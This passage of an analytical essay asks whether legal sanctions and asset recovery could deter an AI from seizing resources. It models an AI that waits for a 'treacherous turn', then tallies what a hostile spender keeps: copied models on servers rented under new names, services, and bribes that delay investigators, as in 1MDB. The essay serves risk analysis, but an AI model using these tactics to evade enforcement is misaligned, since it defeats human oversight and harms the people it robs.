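A court could still recover little from an A-corp that had spent its money, because limited liability would normally cap the owner's loss at their stake in the company. The owner could also withdraw the assets as dividends and close the company, and an AI that expected this would not treat the company's property as its own. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might find it worthwhile to let their AIs use some of the assets for the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary.

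#### Sanctions that humans can afford to impose

Thompson makes a similar point with his zinc model, which doesn't require a new kind of company. In the model, an AI that expects punishment does better by trading than by stealing. One penalty he mentions is the loss of a bond, which is property the AI has handed over in advance as security for good behaviour. A bond would work well against early spending, because the AI cannot spend property that somebody else holds.

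Humans also have to be able to bear the consequences of the punishment they threaten. A government can seize a hundred servers with little disruption, so an AI should believe a threat to do so. Shutting down a national grid to stop an AI spread over millions of computers would do so much harm that the AI might reasonably expect the government to give in.

Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for the harm that containment would do, with secure supplies of food and medicine, and backup power. Officials would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI planning to resist would have to take that into account.

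#### A stake in other people's property rights

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi would let AIs own property directly. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1tn excluding federal property. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and Alaska could not stop them by force. His main answer is that everyone else would then worry about being next. AIs with their own savings would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

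The obvious reply is that Alaskans are useful to other Americans, while humans may one day produce nothing that AIs need. The host of the AXRP interview raised this with Assadi, suggesting that the AIs could cut out everyone who does no useful work. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete too, and so would oppose a rule that the useless lose their property. This is plausible for AIs that expect to be overtaken, but less so for those that expect their owners to keep upgrading them.

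Assadi's essay does not discuss forfeiture, but his argument implies that governments should be careful with it. Human owners still save and invest even though they can forfeit property after a proven offence, so the same rule need not weaken an AI's stake in the legal order. Routinely taking lawful property on suspicion would weaken that stake, which is another reason for a government to buy the servers of an AI that has broken no law instead of confiscating them.

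### An AI that expects to outgrow enforcement

If an AI believes that in three years it will be too powerful for any government to punish, it might obey the law only until then.

Thompson's model can show when the threat stops working. In the earlier example, stealing was worth 100 to the AI (S), trading was worth 20 (E) and the penalty was 30 (P). Let *q* be the AI's estimate of the chance that humans can still retake everything and punish it. Theft is then worth (1 − *q*)S − *q*P on average, so the AI trades only if

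*q* ≥ (S − E)/(S + P)

With these numbers, the threshold is 80/130, or about 62%. An AI that thinks humans have a 90% chance of enforcing the law today will trade. If it expects that chance to fall to 50% in three years, it can trade until then and steal afterwards. In this case, sanctions delay the risk of theft but do not remove it. The delay is valuable if people use it to find out what the AI wants.

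Thompson accepts that sanctions fail against an AI much stronger than any government, and gives three reasons why it might still limit what it takes. If there are several such AIs, humans can move their production to whichever takes the least. If there is only one, it may prefer to tax people and leave them able to work. And if it has only one chance to take anything, humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance.

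The second case depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Suppose it can either take 100 now and only 10 a year afterwards, because people would have little reason to go on producing, or take 40 every year. It chooses 40 a year if its discount factor (the value it puts today on one unit received next year) is at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or two thirds. Thompson expects an AI that does not age to be patient enough. But a patient AI is also more willing to spend years behaving well before it turns on people.

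The three cases describe how people might survive after losing the power to take anything back, so they don't help anyone recover property. They also assume that the AI still wants what humans produce. It might stop wanting it, and prefer to replace the humans, if machines could use the same land and energy more productively.

The proposal for A-corps is also weaker against an AI that is waiting to rebel. Arbel and colleagues argue that, besides the threat of confiscation, lawful business would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help to stop a rogue because they too depend on the legal order. They add that without A-corps, such an AI would still gather resources, but less visibly. These points are reasonable for an AI that is still within reach of enforcement. They also mention that voters could require licences that let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record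 of trustworthy conduct, but an AI planning a treacherous turn would build up an excellent record. A fixed limit on how much computing power each A-corp may hold would be safer, since it would make it harder for the AI to outgrow enforcement, though it would also hold back harmless A-corps.

Assadi's argument is strongest here because it does not depend on human strength. An AI that no longer feared governments would still have to live with other AIs, which might take its property if it set the example by taking property from humans. He doubts that different AIs could coordinate well enough to rob only humans, since they would hide information from one another and struggle to make binding promises.

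He makes an exception for a single AI that overtakes everyone else very quickly. It would have no equals to fear and, in his view, no practical reason not to steal everything. He thought there was a 5–10% chance of runaway self-improvement that could produce such an AI. He last edited the essay in January 2026, and given the speed of progress since then, the figure may be too low.

Outside that exception, his warning about insecure property can be combined with Thompson's numbers. If AIs expected governments to confiscate half of what they earned lawfully, trading would be worth 10 instead of 20, and the threshold for *q* would rise from 62% to 69%. Governments would have to be more certain of catching a thieving AI to deter it as well as before, which would be hardest with an AI that was already outgrowing them.

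## How much is recovered, and how long it takes

In Thompson's model, an AI decides whether to steal partly by estimating how likely people are to take everything back. Statistics on human crime would not give it a clear estimate, because published recovery rates run from 0.2% to well over 100%. Much of this range comes from dividing the money recovered by different totals. Some rates use an estimate of everything criminals earn, including from undetected crimes. Others use only the money that officials had already found, or that a court had ordered someone to pay.

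### Shares of all criminal income

The lowest well-known estimate of the share of criminal money that is seized is 0.2%, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011) combined earlier studies and estimated that criminals had $1.6tn available to launder in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's GDP. The 0.2% comes from dividing the seizures of 38 countries by that amount. According to US State Department data, those countries had seized about $3.1bn in money-laundering cases in 2010 or the latest year available.

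The $3.1bn leaves out most of the world's countries. More than 80% of it came from North America, so the other countries on the list seized at most about $600m between them. Pietschmann and Walker contrast this with the drugs themselves, where police seize more than 20% of illicit opiates and more than 40% of cocaine. They blame poor use of existing treaties. Another reason may be that cocaine is illegal wherever police find it, whereas somebody has to prove where money came from.

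Some of the money is also spent before anyone could seize it. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that wholesale cocaine traffickers had 92% of their gross profits left to launder, but retail dealers had only 46% because they consumed the rest. Large criminals spend a smaller share than small ones because they earn more than they can easily consume. An AI with a large income might still spend most of it, since its living costs are computing bills, which can grow as large as its budget.

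Drawing on a survey of national asset recovery offices, Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) estimates that EU countries froze about €2.4bn a year between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated about €1.2bn a year, while illegal markets generated €110bn a year. On those figures, these countries froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and confiscated about 1.1%.

Only 15 offices had figures for confiscations. Europol averaged them without the highest and lowest, expressed the result as a share of GDP and applied that share to the whole EU. Leaving out the highest figure makes a big difference because, in every year of the survey, one country alone reported confiscating more than €1.2bn, and in 2013 the top figure was almost €4bn. Some countries had reported everything they were holding instead of one year's additions, which may explain the largest figures. If it doesn't explain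 them, the true rate was perhaps 3%.

The confiscation rate does not seem to have risen much since. Agence Europe's *European ministers make better recovery of criminal assets a priority* cites a working paper from Cyprus's presidency of the EU Council, which puts organised crime's income at €139bn a year or more and the rate still below 2%. Both rates depend on uncertain estimates of criminal income, and Europol itself warns that many such estimates are "mythical numbers", a phrase it takes from a 1984 article by Reuter.

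### Stolen state money

The Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR), a partnership between the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, collects data on money that corrupt officials have moved abroad. StAR's *Few and Far*, written with the OECD, covers what the OECD's 34 mostly rich members froze and sent back between 2010 and mid-2012. The World Economic Forum (2014) combines these figures with those from an earlier survey, for a total of $2.623bn frozen and $423.5m returned since 2006.

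Officials in developing and transition countries steal an estimated $20bn to $40bn a year, or $130bn to $260bn over those six and a half years. On that estimate, the OECD countries returned between 0.16% and 0.33% of the stolen money, and they returned 16% of the money they had frozen.

The arithmetic behind that gap is simple:

*Overall recovery rate = share of the money detected × share of the detected money recovered*

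If the authorities detect 5% of criminal proceeds and recover 40% of what they detect, the overall recovery rate is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. The rate would also be 2% if they detected everything and recovered 2% of it. Readers can infer almost nothing from an overall rate about how much the authorities recover from an offender they have already identified.

The 16% is probably lower than the share of frozen money that was eventually returned. The OECD countries froze more than half of the $2.623bn in the last two and a half years of the period, so they had little time to return it. Fourteen of the 34 members also didn't answer the second survey.

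Later totals are larger but harder to use. StAR's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives about $16.5bn, but that figure combines money that governments have only frozen with money they have confiscated or returned. In *Uneven Recovery*, Brimbeuf (2025) analysed the 556 cases in StAR's database, which records more than $10bn returned between 1997 and 2023. That is about $370m a year, or 1–2% of the estimated thefts if officials stole at the same rate throughout. She warns that the database probably contains too many success stories, because about half the countries asked, including Germany, the Netherlands and Canada, had never replied.

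### Collecting from convicted offenders

A UK confiscation order requires a convicted offender to pay a sum from whatever he owns, much like a money judgment. According to the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026), courts in England, Wales and Northern Ireland ordered offenders to pay £367.3m in the year to March 2026. The authorities collected £150.9m that year, equal to 41% of the amount ordered, compared with 71% the year before.

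Collection had hardly changed. Judges had made two exceptionally large orders, worth £154m together (HM Courts & Tribunals Service, *Trust Statement 2025-26*, 2026). Without them, the rate for the latest year would also have been 71%. These percentages mix old and new cases, since much of the money collected in a year relates to earlier orders. By the end of March, offenders had paid 28% of the amounts that courts ordered in 2025–26. One of the two large orders was under appeal.

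Offenders still owed £3.19bn at that point, and the courts service expected to collect only £253m of it. The debt overstates how much money there is to collect. Unpaid orders stay in the total unless a court cancels them, and they carry interest at 8% a year, which makes up 46% of the debt. Another 15% relates to hidden assets. A judge can include these in an order unless the defendant proves that they don't exist, so some of this money may have been spent long ago or may never have existed.

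Large orders have been much harder to collect than small ones. Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025) cites past enforcement rates of more than 90% for orders under £1,000 and 18% for those above £1m. It adds that many orders were unrealistic from the start. The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026) reports that large cases brought in £94.5m in the year to March 2023 but £26m in the year to March 2026.

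A spender with $100m would fall into the large group, but the 18% would be a poor prediction for the spender in the running example. It has $10m in the bank, and its servers and building would still sell for $20m after 18 months. These assets alone come to 30% of the $100m, and a court would know where to find them.

| Money recovered | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1bn seized in 38 countries, about 2010 | $1.6tn available to launder worldwide | 0.2% |
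| $423.5m returned by OECD countries, 2006 to mid-2012 | $130bn–$260bn stolen by officials | 0.16–0.33% |
| €1.2bn a year confiscated in the EU, 2010–14 | €110bn a year from illegal markets | 1.1% |
| $423.5m returned by OECD countries, 2006 to mid-2012 | $2.623bn frozen | 16% |
| £150.9m collected in the UK, year to March 2026 | £367.3m ordered | 41% |
| €1.2bn a year confiscated in the EU, 2010–14 | €2.4bn a year frozen | 50% |

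The last row compares Europol's totals for assets frozen and assets confiscated in the same years. The two totals do not track the same assets, because courts confiscate most property several years after the police freeze it. In some countries victims also get property back before the trial ends, which lowers the confiscation figure even though the property has been recovered.

### Ponzi schemes

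There seems to be no systematic study of recoveries across many Ponzi schemes. Victims rarely get back more than 5% of their losses, according to *2% Recovery Likely For Victims of $220 Million Ponzi Scheme*, a post on the specialist blog Ponzitracker. Its example is a fraud by Gary and Toni Jo Wilder, in which the trustee expected to have $5.2m for victims with claims of nearly $220m.

At the other extreme, Ponzitracker's *Top Ponzi Scheme Recoveries* describes a receiver named Dottore who recovered more than $47m in cash after a fraud that had cost investors $28m. The fraudster, Dadante, had built up a 34% stake in Innotrac. Dottore held shares in the company for several years and then sold them for $35m. The judge called the recovery extraordinary.

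The Madoff Trustee's *Recoveries to Reported Fees Ratio* (2024) describes the Madoff recovery as far above any earlier one, in dollars and as a percentage. Dottore seems to have recovered a higher percentage, though his case was tiny by comparison. Madoff's larger victims have received about 73% of their accepted claims, and FTX's repayment plan offered most creditors about 118% of their claims, valued at 2022 prices.

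One group of victims got back 2% and another more than 100% because the money had gone to different places. Detection cannot explain the gap, since all these fraudsters had been caught. Madoff had paid much of the money to people who were still rich, and Dadante and Bankman-Fried had bought shares that went up. A trustee can recover little if the money went on running costs or to investors who have since spent it and have nothing else.

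### Cooperation, costs and delay

Recovering money found abroad requires help from the country where it is held. The FATF (2025), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rates the effectiveness of more than 80% of jurisdictions in recovering assets as low or moderate. Only Switzerland, the United States and Britain returned stolen state money in both periods that StAR and the OECD surveyed.

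Sometimes a gap in the law prevents money from being returned. In 2016 the telecoms company VimpelCom agreed to a $397.5m settlement over bribes to officials in Uzbekistan. The money stayed in the Dutch treasury because, as Brimbeuf explains, the Netherlands had no legal framework for sending it back. Uzbekistan got nothing, but the case failed only as compensation, because neither VimpelCom nor the officials kept the money.

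Politics also affects whom governments pursue. Brimbeuf cites research finding that some financial centres are more willing to prosecute former politicians in exile than to prosecute people still in power. A spender that has made itself useful to a government may therefore be safe there while they stay on good terms, even after other countries have recognised it as hostile.

The Center for Public Integrity (2013) reported in October that most of the money recovered from Allen Stanford's $7bn fraud had gone on the receiver's costs. In the Madoff case, Picard had spent about $850m by then, or 9 cents per dollar of the $9.5bn he had recovered. If his later totals count the same costs, each dollar he recovered between then and March 2026 cost about 33 cents, presumably because he had settled the easiest large claims first.

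Europol puts the gap between freezing and final confiscation at three to six years. Brimbeuf's average for cross-border corruption cases is 5.52 years, but only about 15% of the cases had both a start and an end date. Some of those apparently have a duration of zero, probably because of mistakes in the forms, which would pull the average down.

Europol suggests that governments confiscate only half of what they freeze partly because assets lose value during long proceedings. At the rate of decline assumed earlier, the example's $20m of servers would be worth about $1.25m after a six-year case.

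### The rate for a spender already recognised as hostile

The objection is about an actor that people eventually recognise as hostile, so the relevant rate is the one after detection, which is 40% in the earlier calculation. The 0.2% and 1.1% figures don't apply because they include a great deal of crime that nobody was investigating.

Investigators who recognise the spender still do not know everything it has paid out. If they could identify only half of the money and recovered 40% of that, they would get back 20% of the total. Police may also catch the more careless criminals, in which case the usual recovery rate after detection would overstate how much could be recovered from a capable AI that had planned to hide its spending.

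On the other hand, governments would pursue a dangerous AI much harder than they pursue an ordinary fraudster. That should raise the recovery rate, but the Russian cases suggest that making recovery a priority is not enough. Western governments cared a great deal about the oligarchs' money but have forfeited only about 5% of what they froze, mainly because they struggled to link it to a crime. That link would be easier to establish if the AI had obtained its money by fraud.

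For a large fraud pursued with determination, the 18% for big British orders and the 73% for Madoff's victims are perhaps reasonable low and high guesses of the share recovered. The range is wide because recovery depends so much on what the spender bought and whom they paid.

Recovery rates also leave out frozen assets that owners cannot use, such as the yachts. British authorities restrained, seized or froze £1.1bn in the year to March 2026, about three times the £345.3m they recovered.

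A low recovery rate does not show that the spender still has the rest of the money. The Wilders' victims could expect to get back about 2% of their money, but the couple had probably kept very little of the other 98%. They were bankrupt and serving prison sentences of 15 and 7 years.

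## What cannot be taken back

A spender with a plan would try to do better than the Wilders by buying things that stay useful and that courts and police cannot return. No one can take back consumed services, knowledge, copied software, influence over people, physical harm, or the use a spender gets from an asset before it is seized. Once everyone recognises the spender as hostile, how much these things help it depends largely on whether it still needs other people in order to benefit from them.

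### Services, knowledge and software

Nobody can return the electricity, labour and rented computing in the $100m example, and *Montanile* shows that such spending can defeat a lien too. The supplier has finished its work, but the spender often needs other people's cooperation to benefit from the results. If it paid staff to write software for sale, for example, the software earns nothing once customers refuse to pay for it. Other services need no later cooperation, such as a year of protection by hired guards, which the spender has already received.

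Knowledge is harder to take back, because a court can confiscate notebooks, forbid people to use what they have learned and hand a patent to the creditors, but it can't make anyone forget. The patent would be of little use to a hostile spender anyway, since it only lets the owner ask a court to stop other people using the invention, and keeping the invention secret doesn't require a court. But knowledge usually needs equipment to be useful. A cheaper way to train AI models requires chips, and a recipe for a new alloy requires a furnace.

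Other people can also make some knowledge worthless without finding the spender. If the spender paid researchers to discover a flaw in a widely used program, it can use the flaw to break into computers only until the program's maker releases a fix and users install it. There is no such fix for knowing how to make a poison, though the spender would still have to get the ingredients.

Similarly, a copy of an AI model can survive the seizure of the servers the model ran on. The copy still needs a machine, but if it rents a server under a new name, it looks like any other customer. Its need for a machine therefore protects people only to the extent that sellers check who is buying.

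### Physical harm

If a spender pays someone to blow up a power station, an insurer can pay to replace the station, but nobody can bring back anyone killed. Physical harm is the clearest exception to the idea that wealth depends on other people's cooperation, because the spender needs nothing more from anyone after the attack.

Most harm does not make the person who caused it more powerful, though. Harm has that effect mainly when it weakens whoever would have stopped them, for instance by destroying police records or the equipment a government needs to respond. Recovering the payment afterwards would then barely matter. Sellers and banks would have to refuse to deal with the attacker before the attack, when they have the least reason to be suspicious.

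### Influence over people

Loyalty and political influence depend on other people's cooperation. A friendly minister is useful only while he is in office and willing to help. He may stop helping when he learns who was paying him, or help more if exposing the spender would expose him too. A court can order a party to repay a donation, but repayment does not reverse any effect the donation had on an election.

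That makes influence an uncertain purchase, but unlike electricity or research results, it can stop officials from pursuing the rest of the money. The best-documented example involves the theft of about $4.5bn from a Malaysian state company.

### 1MDB

Malaysia's government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009 to invest in the country's development. Najib Razak, then both prime minister and finance minister, chaired its board of advisers. The businessman Jho Low had no official position there but controlled much of what it did. The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2020) alleges that Low, company officials and others diverted 1MDB's money in four stages.

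| Years | Stated purpose of the money | Amount diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | A joint venture with PetroSaudi, an oil company | More than $1bn |
| 2012 | Investments funded by two bond sales | About $1.37bn |
| 2013 | A joint venture with an Abu Dhabi company, funded by a third bond sale | More than $1.26bn |
| 2014 | Buying back options from the same Abu Dhabi company | About $850m |

The 2012 money went to a company in the British Virgin Islands with almost the same name as a subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi state fund. Part of the 2014 money passed through a circle of accounts and returned to 1MDB disguised as proceeds from its first investment, which hid the loss. Like Madoff's payments to his early investors, this spending delayed the discovery of the fraud.

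People at Falcon Bank, a Swiss private bank, were suspicious almost at once. In March 2013 its chief executive told Low that the paperwork for the latest transfers was "a joke", but the bank processed them anyway, apparently in part because its chairman vouched for them. Later that year its compliance staff questioned the art purchases, and the buyers could not pay for a Van Gogh drawing they had won at auction for $5.5m. Low then bought it himself with other money from 1MDB. So a bank may keep serving a customer it suspects, and even if it refuses, the customer may have money elsewhere.

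Low and his associates bought houses and apartments in New York, Beverly Hills and London, more than $200m of art, a $35m jet, diamonds, a stake in EMI's music publishing business and a 305-foot yacht called the *Equanimity*. They also paid for the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. All of these purchases left assets that officials could pursue.

#### The prime minister's account

Some of the money from the 2013 bond sale went to Najib, who appears in the complaint as "Malaysian Official 1". His account received $620m on 21 March and another $61m four days later. In August he sent $620m back to the account it had come from, and $27.3m of that paid for a pink diamond necklace for his wife.

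Malaysia held a general election in May, between the two transfers. Najib had written seven cheques to his party, Umno, in April, according to The Edge Markets' *Forfeiture action to recover money from Umno, Wanita MCA dismissed* (2020). A High Court judge, Mohamed Zaini Mazlan, put their total at RM245m (about $80m at the time) and found that the party had spent the money on the election, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Court dismisses govt’s bid to seize RM192 million from Umno headquarters* (2020). The total is more than the $61m Najib did not send back, but his account had also received at least $50m of 1MDB's money in 2011 and 2012.

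Najib remained prime minister after the election. It is impossible to say whether he would have done so without the money.

In June 2019, after Najib had lost power, Malaysia's anti-corruption commission tried to recover RM270m that he had paid to 41 people and organisations. Most of it had gone to Umno, and the commission had already frozen about RM193m in the party's bank account. The judge, Zaini, refused to order forfeiture of the frozen money, because Najib's money had been spent long before and the balance had come from companies and other sources. In September 2021 the Court of Appeal agreed that Najib's money "had all been used up". The Edge Malaysia reported that the judges also thought it unfair to take money from businesses that had sold things without knowing where the payment came from, including one that had supplied headscarves to party members.

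Prosecutors dropped their last appeals in early 2023 and returned the money they had frozen, without giving a reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt drops appeal to forfeit RM194mil in alleged 1MDB money* (2023).

The claim failed in large part because the commission had to find the original money or something bought with it, and neither remains after an election campaign. A claim for the value of the gift, like the one an American trustee can bring, would have avoided this problem, and Umno had enough in the bank to pay most of it. That payment would have helped public finances and might have hurt the party's later campaigns, but it would not have changed who governed Malaysia from 2013 to 2018.

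#### The inquiry that stopped

Malaysian investigators began looking into 1MDB in 2014, while Najib was in office, and resumed in 2018, according to the ruling in New Straits Times' *Judge Sequerah's full judgement in Najib's 1MDB case* (2024). Evidence at his trial showed that the attorney general's office, the police, the anti-corruption commission and the central bank formed a joint task force in 2015. That same year, the attorney general and the commission's head and deputy heads lost their posts, and the task force ceased to exist.

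Najib testified that ending it was an administrative decision, not his. The judge, Collin Lawrence Sequerah, found that Najib had disbanded it and had also asked the central bank's governor to clear him publicly (Free Malaysia Today, *Najib took ‘drastic’ action after 1MDB scandal broke out, says judge*, 2025). In January 2016 the new attorney general announced that the $681m had been a personal gift from the Saudi royal family. Almost ten years later, Sequerah rejected this explanation as a "tale that surpassed even those from the Arabian Nights", Dawn reported.

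This is the strongest form of the objection. A man accused of taking public money spent some of it on an election, stayed in office and used the office to stop the people investigating him. Every other tool described so far works only if somebody is free to use it.

But Najib was already prime minister when the money arrived. His power over the investigators came from his office, and the money can at most have helped him keep it. A fraudster or an AI outside government would have to buy that power, which is much harder than keeping it, and any official they approached could report the attempt.

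He also had no control outside Malaysia. American prosecutors filed their first forfeiture complaints in July 2016, when he had almost two years left in office. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seeks to Recover More Than $1 Billion Obtained from Corruption* announced claims to the jet, the film, the paintings and the property. The prosecutors could act because the money had passed through American banks, and nobody in Malaysia could dismiss them. But it would have made little sense to return the proceeds to a government led by one of the suspects.

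#### After the change of government

Najib's coalition lost the May 2018 election. His successor, Mahathir Mohamad, reopened the investigation, and a new task force froze Umno's accounts, as DW's *Malaysian freezes opposition party bank accounts* reported. Indonesia seized the yacht *Equanimity* the same year, and it now has a new owner and name.

Large sums then began to reach Malaysia, totalling about $1.4bn by June 2024, according to the IRS's *Justice Department repatriates $1.4B misappropriated 1MDB funds to Malaysia* (2024). That is 31% of the $4.5bn, or two thirds of the $2.1bn that American prosecutors had sought to forfeit. The total excludes money that Singapore and other countries returned on their own.

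In a settlement that month, Low (who is still a fugitive) and others gave up assets worth over $100m, including about $67m of property and cash in Hong Kong, Switzerland and Singapore, according to the US Department of Justice. The department values another set of agreements, covering a Picasso, other art and jewellery, at nearly $85m. Riza Aziz, Najib's stepson and a founder of the company that made *The Wolf of Wall Street*, had earlier settled claims to more than $60m.

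Najib's influence did not keep him out of prison. A court convicted him in July 2020 in a related case over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary, and he has been in prison since losing his final appeal in August 2022. In December 2025 Sequerah sentenced him to another 15 years and fined him RM11.4bn for abuse of power and money laundering (Bernama's *Judge* (2026)). He is appealing, and on 2 December 2026 the Court of Appeal gave him 90 more days to file his petition (Free Malaysia Today's *Najib peroleh lanjutan 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB* (2026)).

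His influence did not disappear completely either. By the time of his first conviction, the government that had charged him had fallen, and Fortune (2020) noted that its replacement depended on the party he once led. Two years later, Fortune (2022) described his public image as successfully rehabilitated. In 2024 the Pardons Board cut his first sentence from 12 years to six. The Malaysian Bar wants to challenge that decision, and the Court of Appeal will rule on 7 January whether it may, according to The Star's *Jan 7 set for decision on Malaysian Bar's appeal over Najib's sentence* (2026). The money he gave his party in 2013 may have had nothing to do with any of this. Najib came from a political family and had spent decades in politics, and voters had other reasons to like him.

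### How much the spender keeps

Najib's government held up the domestic inquiry for about three years, during which Low and his associates could still use much of what they had bought. Time spent on a yacht cannot be recovered. With productive assets, the spender also keeps whatever the assets produced in that time, unless officials can find and take it. If servers earn money that stays in a bank, a pursuer can go after it. But if the spender uses the servers to train a model and copies it, or spends the earnings on more services, there may be nothing left to recover.

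A simple sum puts these benefits together:

*Benefit kept = value of what cannot be returned + use of seizable assets until seizure + (chance of escaping seizure × their remaining value)*

In the running example, the spender bought $25m of services and $40m of servers and buildings. If the services were worth what they cost, the spender keeps $25m of value from them. If the servers and buildings yield 30% of their cost a year, or $12m, in forms that nobody can recover, the spender gains another $18m in the 18 months before officials arrive. If the servers and buildings would then sell for $20m, and there is a 10% chance that officials fail to seize them, that chance is worth $2m. In total, the spender keeps $45m on average.

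The numbers are only illustrative, especially the 30% and the 10%, but varying the delay shows which parts of the sum matter. The table again assumes that the resale value halves every 18 months.

| Time until seizure | Services | Use of the servers | Chance of escape × remaining value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $25m | $1m | $3.8m | $29.8m |
| 6 months | $25m | $6m | $3.2m | $34.2m |
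| 18 months | $25m | $18m | $2m | $45m |
| 36 months | $25m | $36m | $1m | $62m |
| 54 months | $25m | $54m | $0.5m | $79.5m |

Services are the largest part of the unrecoverable total for the first 25 months, and server use is the largest after that. The chance of escape adds little at any point. Acting after six months instead of 18 reduces the total by almost $11m, whereas making escape impossible at 18 months would reduce it by only $2m. Officials can stop the total from growing by cutting off power to the servers, even if they don't own them.

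The last column before the total would matter much more if the servers were in a country that refused to help. With a 90% chance of escape, the spender would keep $61m after 18 months instead of $45m.

Two of the assumptions favour the spender. Old servers produce less valuable work than new ones because competitors have faster machines. If the yield fell as quickly as the resale value, the servers would produce about $13m in the first 18 months and could never produce more than about $26m, however long officials took. The calculation may also count the same benefit twice. If all $25m of services were used to run these servers, the spender's only benefit from the services would be what the servers produced, and its total after 18 months would be $20m.

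The calculation can also estimate what influence is worth. Suppose the $15m of gifts in the example bought a three-year delay, like the one in Malaysia's inquiry, so that officials arrived after 54 months instead of 18. With a steady yield, the spender would gain $34.5m and keep it even if the recipients later had to repay every dollar. With the falling yield, it would gain only about $8m, less than the gifts cost, so the delay would be worth buying only if the assets stayed productive.

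The spender must also be able to use what it keeps. Suppose sellers refuse to deal with it once they recognise it, and it can then use only a fifth of what it got from the services and the servers, perhaps because it has a trained model but nowhere to run it. Its total after 18 months is then $5m + $3.6m + $2m = $10.6m.

Thompson's model gives a rough idea of whether such amounts would make theft worthwhile. In the earlier example, theft was worthwhile only if the thief kept more than half of the stolen value, so a spender that keeps $45m of its $100m would have done slightly better to trade honestly. If it expects to keep the servers for two years, with a steady yield and full use of what they produce, theft is the better choice. If it expects to use only a fifth of what it gains, theft leaves it with a loss after the penalty, even if officials take four and a half years to arrive.
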